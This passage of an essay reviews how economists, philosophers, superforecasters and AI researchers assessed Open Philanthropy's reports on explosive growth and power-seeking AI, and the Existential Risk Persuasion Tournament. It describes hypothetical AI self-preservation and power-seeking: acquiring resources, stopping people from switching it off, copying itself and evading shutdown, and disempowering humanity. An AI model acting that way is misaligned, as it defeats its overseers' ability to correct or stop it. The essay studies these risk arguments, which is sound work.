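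In 2021 Jones also saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work, and he thought that would need a different kind of AI. By 2026 the heads of major AI companies were saying that AGI had arrived. This part of the review, the furthest from Jones's field, has aged worst, but the bottleneck argument doesn't depend on it.

### The argument since 2021

AI has improved, but Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, saw no sign that the two camps in the growth debate were converging. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, while others thought growth of 30% a year was plausible, which would add nearly 1,300% over the same period. Potlogea and Ho describe a new model, GATE, meant to bring economists and AI specialists together. The economist Ben Golub reviewed it and credited it for including bottlenecks,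 but wanted more detail on how people and AI would complement each other, an issue close to the one Jones and Davidson had debated four years earlier. In a 2026 survey of economists, AI experts and superforecasters, no group forecast 30% growth.

Surveys of this kind can miss what written reviews reveal. Davidson examined an earlier survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. The experts rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10 on average. The organisers showed them data for the twentieth century only and didn't mention AI, so the answers reflect what the experts expected by default and don't show what they would have said about an economy in which machines do all the work.

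### Reviews of the AI timelines report

Davidson's other 2021 report for Open Philanthropy was about when AGI might arrive. It defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson compared AGI with past technological developments and estimated a probability of about 20% that it would arrive by 2100. The reviewers included two philosophers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies reasoning about uncertainty.

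When someone online called the economists' reviews strongly negative, Davidson disagreed. The passages quoted against the report were criticisms that its numbers were too precise and that it should use more than one probability measure, which means accepting that the evidence fits several sets of probabilities and reporting them all. None of the passages included a claim that 20% was too high or too low. Halpern also called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen.

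The same criticism applies to the growth report. Davidson cites probabilities of human-level AI by 2080 that range from 4%, his own lowest estimate, to 90%, the highest estimate from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is about 4% using the first and 54% using the second. A reviewer can point this out without knowing anything about machine learning or growth theory.

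## Reviews of a report on power-seeking AI

Jones declined to put a probability on explosive growth, so nobody can say how far he and Davidson differed. Another Open Philanthropy report from 2021 makes such a comparison much easier. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one argument into six premises and put a probability on each. Open Philanthropy, his employer, asked reviewers to put their own probabilities on the premises.

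Carlsmith asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so an AI that plans well and has a slightly wrong goal may have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from switching it off. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

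### Six premises and their product

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it understands what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith's premises, all with a deadline of 2070, are:

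1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. **High-impact failures:** some of them do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas (65%).
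5. **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. **Catastrophe:** that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises. Multiplying the six gives 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. He also admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood, and that low and high guesses for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%.

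### The twelve reviewers

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects reviews from twelve people. An academic economist who works on AI wrote another but declined to publish it in the same form. The table gives four of the six premises and each reviewer's overall probability.

| Reviewer | Field | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Overall |
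|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | AI safety research | 85% | 95% | – | – | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecasting; trained in philosophy | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecasting | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | Machine learning and AI safety | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosophy | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
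| David Wallace | Philosophy of physics | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous | Software engineer in an AI research team | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous | Academic computer scientist | over 99% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | Philosophy | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

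The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest. The median is about 3% and the mean about 17%, so a summary of the reviewers' estimates depends heavily on which average it uses.

A reader was surprised to find no mainstream machine-learning researchers on the list of reviewers. According to the reply, Open Philanthropy approached a few people because it expected them to disagree with the report in one direction or the other, and others because they were thoughtful and had different backgrounds. It found some through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with many philosophers, and a few in other ways. It would have welcomed more machine-learning researchers, but learning their reactions in particular wasn't its priority.

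Choosing people who disagree is a good way to collect objections, but it also guarantees a wide range, so the spread in the table is weak evidence of how much AI researchers or philosophers disagree in general.

### Where the reviewers split

Reviewers disagreed least about the incentives premise. All but one of those who answered gave it a probability between 50% and 90%. Most of the difference between Thorstad and Kokotajlo comes from the premises in the middle of the argument. They gave the timelines premise 75% and 77%, and both gave the last premise 98%, but their overall probabilities were 0.00002% and 65%.

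Other pairs of reviewers disagree on several questions. Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's, and no single question accounts for most of the gap. Lifland's figure is five times as high for alignment difficulty, 2.7 times for disempowerment, 2.2 times for timelines, 1.8 times for high-impact failures, and slightly higher for the other two.

Reviewers with similar totals can also disagree widely. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both came to 2%, but Wallace's figure is low because he thought APS systems were unlikely to be possible by 2070. If they are possible, his other answers imply a 17% chance that humanity is disempowered, compared with 8% for Carlsmith's and under 4% for the engineer's. A post-AGI scenario assumes that powerful AI exists, and on that assumption Wallace is one of the more worried reviewers.

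The reviewers' estimates don't clearly divide by discipline. The four reviewers listed only as philosophers, including Wallace, gave totals from 0.00002% to 12%, while Kokotajlo, who also trained in philosophy, gave 65%. The three highest totals came from people who work on AI risk or forecasting, but Garfinkel, who also works on AI risk, gave one of the lowest. The two anonymous reviewers from computing gave the highest figures for timelines but had low totals. An effect of discipline would be hard to detect with only one to five reviewers per field, some of them invited because of their opinions.

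The reviewers' reasons are more useful than their fields. Much of the argument about high-impact failures and disempowerment concerns warning shots, which are smaller disasters that would alert people in time. Aschenbrenner thought competition and correction usually keep dangerous agents in check, and offered China as an example of an agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, a huge military and, in his view, bad aims. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expected few useful warnings. He thought that ability rises in jumps, and that an AI might go quickly from harmless to designing microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually.

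Soares's scenario depends on the claim that thinking is the only real obstacle to building such machines. None of the twelve reviewers was a molecular biologist, who could have said how much of the work would need slow experiments instead.

Thorstad's extremely low total depends heavily on the 0.1% he gave alignment difficulty. He wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, and has pursued that objection since. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examines attempts to state the case for power-seeking mathematically. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the case needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a strong version. Readers can assess that argument without deciding whether 0.1% was a sensible estimate.

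Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as disempowerment, so reviewers may have been estimating the probability of different events. Garfinkel, answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found it hard to put a probability on disempowerment because he couldn't picture the world in question. In Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, for example, computer copies of human minds run the economy, and Garfinkel could see a case both for and against calling that disempowerment. Carlsmith replied that it depended partly on whether the copies counted as human and on how deliberate the change had been.

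### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the same report. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives the results. Twenty-one superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. They then discussed the questions online with other superforecasters, and everyone could make final updates in May 2023. The table shows the median answers and, for each set of numbers, the running product down to that row.

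| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith's product so far | May 2023 product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
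| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| **Overall answer** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** | | |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying the probabilities gives similar chances of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI, 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave that a 38% chance, and the superforecasters' medians imply 2%. If they had used his figures for the last two premises, the product of their medians would have been 4%.

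Good Judgment labelled ten of the original 21 forecasters as AI experts. Their median overall answer in 2022 was about 0.15%, compared with about 0.35% for the eight others who gave a single number. Knowing about AI therefore didn't make these forecasters more worried overall, but it may have changed their reasons. The AI experts had a higher median for alignment difficulty (65% against 40%) and a lower one for high-impact failures (13.5% against 40%). They apparently thought that safe systems would be hard to build, but that people would avoid deploying dangerous ones or limit the damage.

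The groups differed most on the last premise, that losing power forever would be a catastrophe. The AI experts' median was 20% and the others' was about 97%. This is mainly a moral question, so technical knowledge shouldn't matter much. Some people may have misread the question. One AI expert gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%, and an overall probability of 5%. If those were conditional forecasts, the overall probability should have been under 0.01%. This person seems to have estimated the chance of the whole story up to each premise, instead of assuming that the earlier premises were true. Organisers who ask for conditional forecasts should check for this before publishing the medians.

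### Why the medians don't multiply

The May 2023 medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median overall answer was 1%. Both figures are correct, because a different person can give the middle answer to each question. Suppose three people judge an argument with two premises. Ann gives the premises probabilities of 20% and 90%, and Bob gives them 90% and 20%, so both have an overall answer of 18%. Only the third person, Carol, answers differently in the two cases below.

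| Carol's answers | Carol's total | Median for each premise | Product of the medians | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 4% | 20% and 20% | 4% | 18% |
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 90% and 90% | 81% | 18% |

The product of the medians can therefore greatly understate or overstate what people think. The superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.9% in 2022, three times their median overall answer, but in 2023 the product was only a fifth of their median overall answer. Forecasters could also give an overall probability that didn't match the probabilities they gave the premises. The median overall answer is the better summary of their conclusion, but the medians for the premises still help show where they differ from Carlsmith.

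### Eighty per cent and forty per cent for 2070

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the chance they gave APS systems by that date. The questions set different standards. The APS question is whether it will be possible and affordable to build a system that beats the best humans at some set of important tasks, while the AGI question is whether AGI will exist.

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, started the superforecaster project before its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. The project's AGI questions closely match those in the fund's essay contest. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* describes the contest's standard for AGI. For any human who can do any job, some computer program must be able to do the same job for $25 an hour or less, or AI must transform the world just as deeply in some other way. An AI that outperforms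 every scientist and military strategist but can't replace a plumber or a nurse could pass the APS test and fail this one.

So the two answers are compatible. But if AGI is possible only when APS systems are, the answers imply a 40% chance that in 2070 people can build APS systems but don't have AGI. That is a high probability for a world in which AI is better than any human at some of the most powerful kinds of work and hasn't transformed the economy. Carlsmith also wondered whether the difference in definitions justified such a large gap.

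The superforecasters gave AGI by 2043 a 12% chance, which people who think AGI has already arrived will find too low. They also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. Multiplied by 40%, that is 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for the six-premise argument. The extra 130 years could explain the difference, so the answers don't contradict each other. The 6%, 1% and 0.2% figures are answers to different questions, though any of them could be quoted as the superforecasters' view of AI risk.

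### Why Carlsmith moved little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after reading the superforecasters' reviews. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. Beckstead had made a similar point, describing superforecasters as a "lay jury" of careful, impartial people who had shown their skill only on shorter-term events. Carlsmith also saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last premise, which he thought was largely a matter of ethics. That is a fair point, but it explains little of the gap between his estimate and theirs, since replacing their 40% with his 95% raises their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

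Carlsmith added that he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less about AI than he does. Expected disagreement should change his mind less than a surprise would, but he recognised that it should still change it a little. Suppose he had been 80% sure that the superforecasters would give lower estimates than his, and that higher estimates would have raised his own by four percentage points. Lower estimates should then reduce it by one point, so that the expected change is zero. He hadn't written down a forecast of their answers, so he couldn't do this calculation properly. A scenario writer who plans to consult reviewers could easily record a forecast beforehand.

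Carlsmith noticed a weakness in his first reason, that the arguments didn't persuade him. Most people in this debate know the same considerations and disagree about how much weight to give each. Good forecasters may weigh them better without being able to explain how, in which case their numbers would contain information that their written reviews don't. But nobody has had the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require on a question like the disempowerment of humanity. Domain experts' risk estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also stayed well above the superforecasters' after the two groups debated.

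### Does splitting a story into stages bias the total?

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low and partly blamed the method. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total too much, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone who should be 98% sure of each of six premises never goes above 90%, the total falls from 89% to 53%. Soares instead used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with only three premises. He gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that even this was too low.

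Forecasters may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, efforts to control it have gone badly, and a forecaster who still has today's world in mind may rate the chance of disempowerment too low. A forecaster who forgets that governments would also be alarmed by then may rate it too high.

Some of the reviewers' answers fit Soares's objection. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. Garfinkel got 0.4% by multiplying, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. However, one superforecaster's premises multiplied to 16% and the overall answer was 12%, so splitting the question into premises doesn't always lower the result. A gap between the two figures also doesn't show which one is wrong, and the direct guess may be the biased one.

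Using fewer premises has its own problem, because one premise can hide several steps. For AI to disempower humanity permanently, it would have to escape control, overcome resistance from humans and any AI systems on their side, and then keep its power forever. Someone might casually give the whole premise a 40% probability, yet on reflection give each of the three steps 60%, which multiplies to only 22%. Carlsmith makes the general point about hidden steps. He also had a related doubt about his whole argument, which is that detailed pictures of the future like this one usually turn out to be wrong.

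Lifland objected to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen and so leads readers to imagine one dangerous system and the ways people might stop it. Lifland would also ask what must go right for the world to become safe, as a board-game player looks for a position that is close to winning. For the world to be safe, no company or government can be able to release a dangerous system, including those that haven't started building one yet. Under this framing, survival requires many things to go right, so the reluctance to give high probabilities would raise the estimate of risk.

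Carlsmith tried to test for these effects by condensing his six-premise argument into three premises, and by reframing both versions around the chance of avoiding catastrophe. He got about 5% risk every time, but this wasn't an independent test because he had deliberately made the numbers consistent and was already used to the six premises. A better test would randomly assign reviewers to different versions. Good Judgment's survey used a simpler check, asking each superforecaster whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly different answer from estimating the total directly, and in which direction.

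## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and domain experts argued with each other in the tournament, whereas the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report discussed it mainly among themselves. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, and whether people who were accurate on short-run questions tended to hold a particular view of the long run.

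The questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some researchers rely heavily on the answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats them as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, but warns that they may be wrong.

### Who took part and what they did

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives these two numbers the other way round, which must be a mistake, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

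The experts mostly worked in university departments, research labs and think tanks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes the organisers' description of them, which mentions well-published AI researchers from leading labs, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought that a respectable publication on one of the risks had been enough to qualify. The blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether some of the "AI experts" just made robot arms. McCluskey met only a fraction of the participants, so he may have missed the AI researchers. But the tournament's figures for "the AI experts" describe only a couple of dozen people. Of those who answered the AI extinction question, 27 counted as experts on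 AI and another 44 as experts on something else.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again and updated their forecasts. Finally, the teams read summaries written by other teams, and everyone could update their forecasts one last time. Starting with solo forecasts let the organisers record what people thought before anyone had influenced them, which Sandia's procedure for its nuclear waste panel did not.

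### Scoring a forecast for 2100

For questions that would be settled by 2030, the organisers could use an ordinary scoring rule that compares each probability with what happened. They also rewarded participants for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Neither method works for a question about 2100, because nobody will know the answer in time to pay anyone. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had described the same difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, noting that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for long-run ones.

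The organisers' solution was reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and predicted those of other groups, and the organisers scored the predictions. In this invented example, the other groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction caused by AI are 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. The penalty is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual medians, in percentage points, which is simpler than a real scoring rule.

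| | Own estimate | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Eli | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| Fay | 10% | 8% | 12% | 7.6 + 9 = 16.6 |

Dana and Fay think extinction is equally likely, but Dana understands other people's views much better and so scores much better. If the true risk is 10%, no one will ever be able to tell from the scores that Eli was wrong.

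The case for the method is that careful people with the same evidence should reach similar answers. If Dana expects the other groups to try hard to answer correctly, her best guess at their answer is close to her best guess at the truth. This is reasonable for many questions but much less so for AI risk, where everyone knows that intelligent people disagree. Predicting the other groups' answers then becomes a separate task from estimating the risk.

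The obvious objection is that this rewards guessing the consensus. Someone with good evidence that is hard to explain gains nothing by using it, since the other groups won't have it. Asking each person for two numbers should reduce the pressure to conform, but only if participants understand that nobody will compare their own estimates with the median.

The participants who best predicted others' answers also tended to give the lowest probabilities of an AI disaster. The sceptics may have been better forecasters, but the makeup of the group could also explain the result. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and more than half of the participants were superforecasters, who mostly thought the risk was low. A sceptic who assumed that everyone agreed with him would therefore predict the group's answers better than a worried participant who did the same, whatever the actual risk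 from AI.

### The gap that four months of argument didn't close

Both groups gave their final answers in October 2022. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI.

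Dividing the second row by the first suggests that superforecasters saw roughly an 18% chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone, and experts 25%. These figures are approximate because the ratio of two medians isn't the median of the individual ratios. So most of the disagreement is about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people. When superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's premises, they roughly agreed with him about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster but disagreed about what would follow it. Both results make sense if the main dispute is whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into one that kills a tenth of humanity.

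Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the estimates together. Avital Morris, who worked on the project, writes that participants disagreed about extinction caused by AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The second finding suggests that these participants misread the debate. The first can also be explained without bias, because someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it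 far surpasses human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The sceptics faced just as little risk of embarrassment over 2100, so if Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues are right about confirmation bias, their explanation applies to the sceptics as well.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Critics of the tournament thought the two sides had so many other questions to answer that they didn't have enough time to understand each other. The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected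 them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested some of the concerned participants.

Both groups, like some of Carlsmith's reviewers, were chosen for their opinions, so the tournament's estimates of 3% and 0.38% are a better guide to how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition, which could also include a world where AI permanently takes power but leaves billions of people alive.

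| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. This news seems to have influenced the concerned participants more than the sceptics' arguments did.

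Estimates also varied widely within each group. The highest sceptic's final estimate was 20,000 times the lowest, a larger ratio than the one between the groups' medians, where the concerned group's was about 170 times the sceptics'. In percentage points, though, the concerned group looks more divided. Estimates as small as 0.0001% may not mean much. Morris notes that people often treat a tiny probability as zero until someone asks them to think about it, and then overestimate it. Morris also notes that researchers don't yet know whether good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%.

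Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which they take as moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's beliefs omitted the first argument on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Lifland had made nearly the same argument when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If they never took in the opposite framing, 80 hours may not have been enough, or the organisers may have marked the summaries too generously.

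### They agreed that AGI would come

The two groups largely agreed about whether powerful AI would exist by 2100. The organisers defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The organisers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Many also thought it very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. That explains only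 part of the gap, because the concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was still 32%, compared with 1% for the sceptics.

This complicates the choice of reviewers for a post-AGI scenario, which assumes AGI has arrived and so covers the period these two groups disagree about. A sceptic would probably object to a story in which AI runs the world by 2060, and a concerned reviewer would probably object to one in which people are still in charge.

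The groups disagreed less about longer periods. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Many sceptics thought their own estimates for this century were worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk".

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader replied that this reliance on theory might not reflect a difference in temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen. Another answered that a position isn't more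 likely to be true because it is hard to argue for, and that an argument that fails to move people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. The strength of that reply depends on whether those records are evidence of good judgment on this kind of question.

### What would change their minds by 2030

The participants also looked for "cruxes", which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. A good crux has to be reasonably likely to go either way and matter to the forecaster. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by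 the probability of each outcome, has to equal her current 20%.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. The table lists the median answers to seven of these questions. For comparison, the groups' initial estimates of the risk were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk by 2100 if it happens: concerned | Risk by 2100 if it happens: sceptics |
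|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in two incidents, the second worse than the first | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
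| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The crux in the first row was one of the best for bringing the sides together. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would multiply their estimate by ten if evaluators found these abilities in a real system. The concerned group would be a little less worried if years passed without such a finding. However, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

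This is partly arithmetic, since someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. Otherwise, 0.1% would already be too low. The sceptics therefore had to expect that they probably wouldn't change their minds much, whatever question the organisers chose.

Each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics looked to superforecasters, and the concerned group looked to five alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, both of whom had reviewed Carlsmith's report. If those researchers became much less worried, the median sceptic's view would not change at all. It is reasonable to follow people whose reasoning you trust, but if everyone on a panel does it, ten reviewers may provide little more evidence than two or three.

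Explosive growth, the subject of Davidson's report, mattered to the median person on either side, but near-term growth didn't. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. They thought this 43% likely, and the sceptics thought it 2% likely. The question will take decades to settle, so it can't help anyone choose between the two groups soon.

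The estimates in the table are rough. The concerned group's estimate of the risk falls to 17% if AI kills people in two escalating incidents, presumably because the deaths would alert governments. But when participants answered a quick version of the question, spending about ten minutes on it instead of an hour, their median was 37%. The group seems not to have had a settled view on whether small disasters make large ones less likely, and Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed about this.

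### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate on these as experts forecasting in their own fields. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

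The groups performed about equally overall, but they differed clearly on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
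| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

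The strength of this evidence in the experts' favour depends on whether the four questions are independent. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes reflect unexpectedly fast progress in language models. If they amount to a single question, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1, which is weak evidence for the experts.

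The climate questions give another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. They may have understood AI better, or they may expect a lot of progress everywhere and have been lucky with AI. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right. A scenario writer who asks only AI researchers about AI, and only energy researchers about energy, could end up with a world in which everything moves too fast.

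Individual forecasters, whether superforecasters or experts, were no more accurate than simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. Tetlock's earlier experts had also been less accurate than simple rules. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but they didn't beat extending the trend.

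### Can a track record choose the reviewers?

The organisers also sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' views on the risks by 2100. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-run risks.

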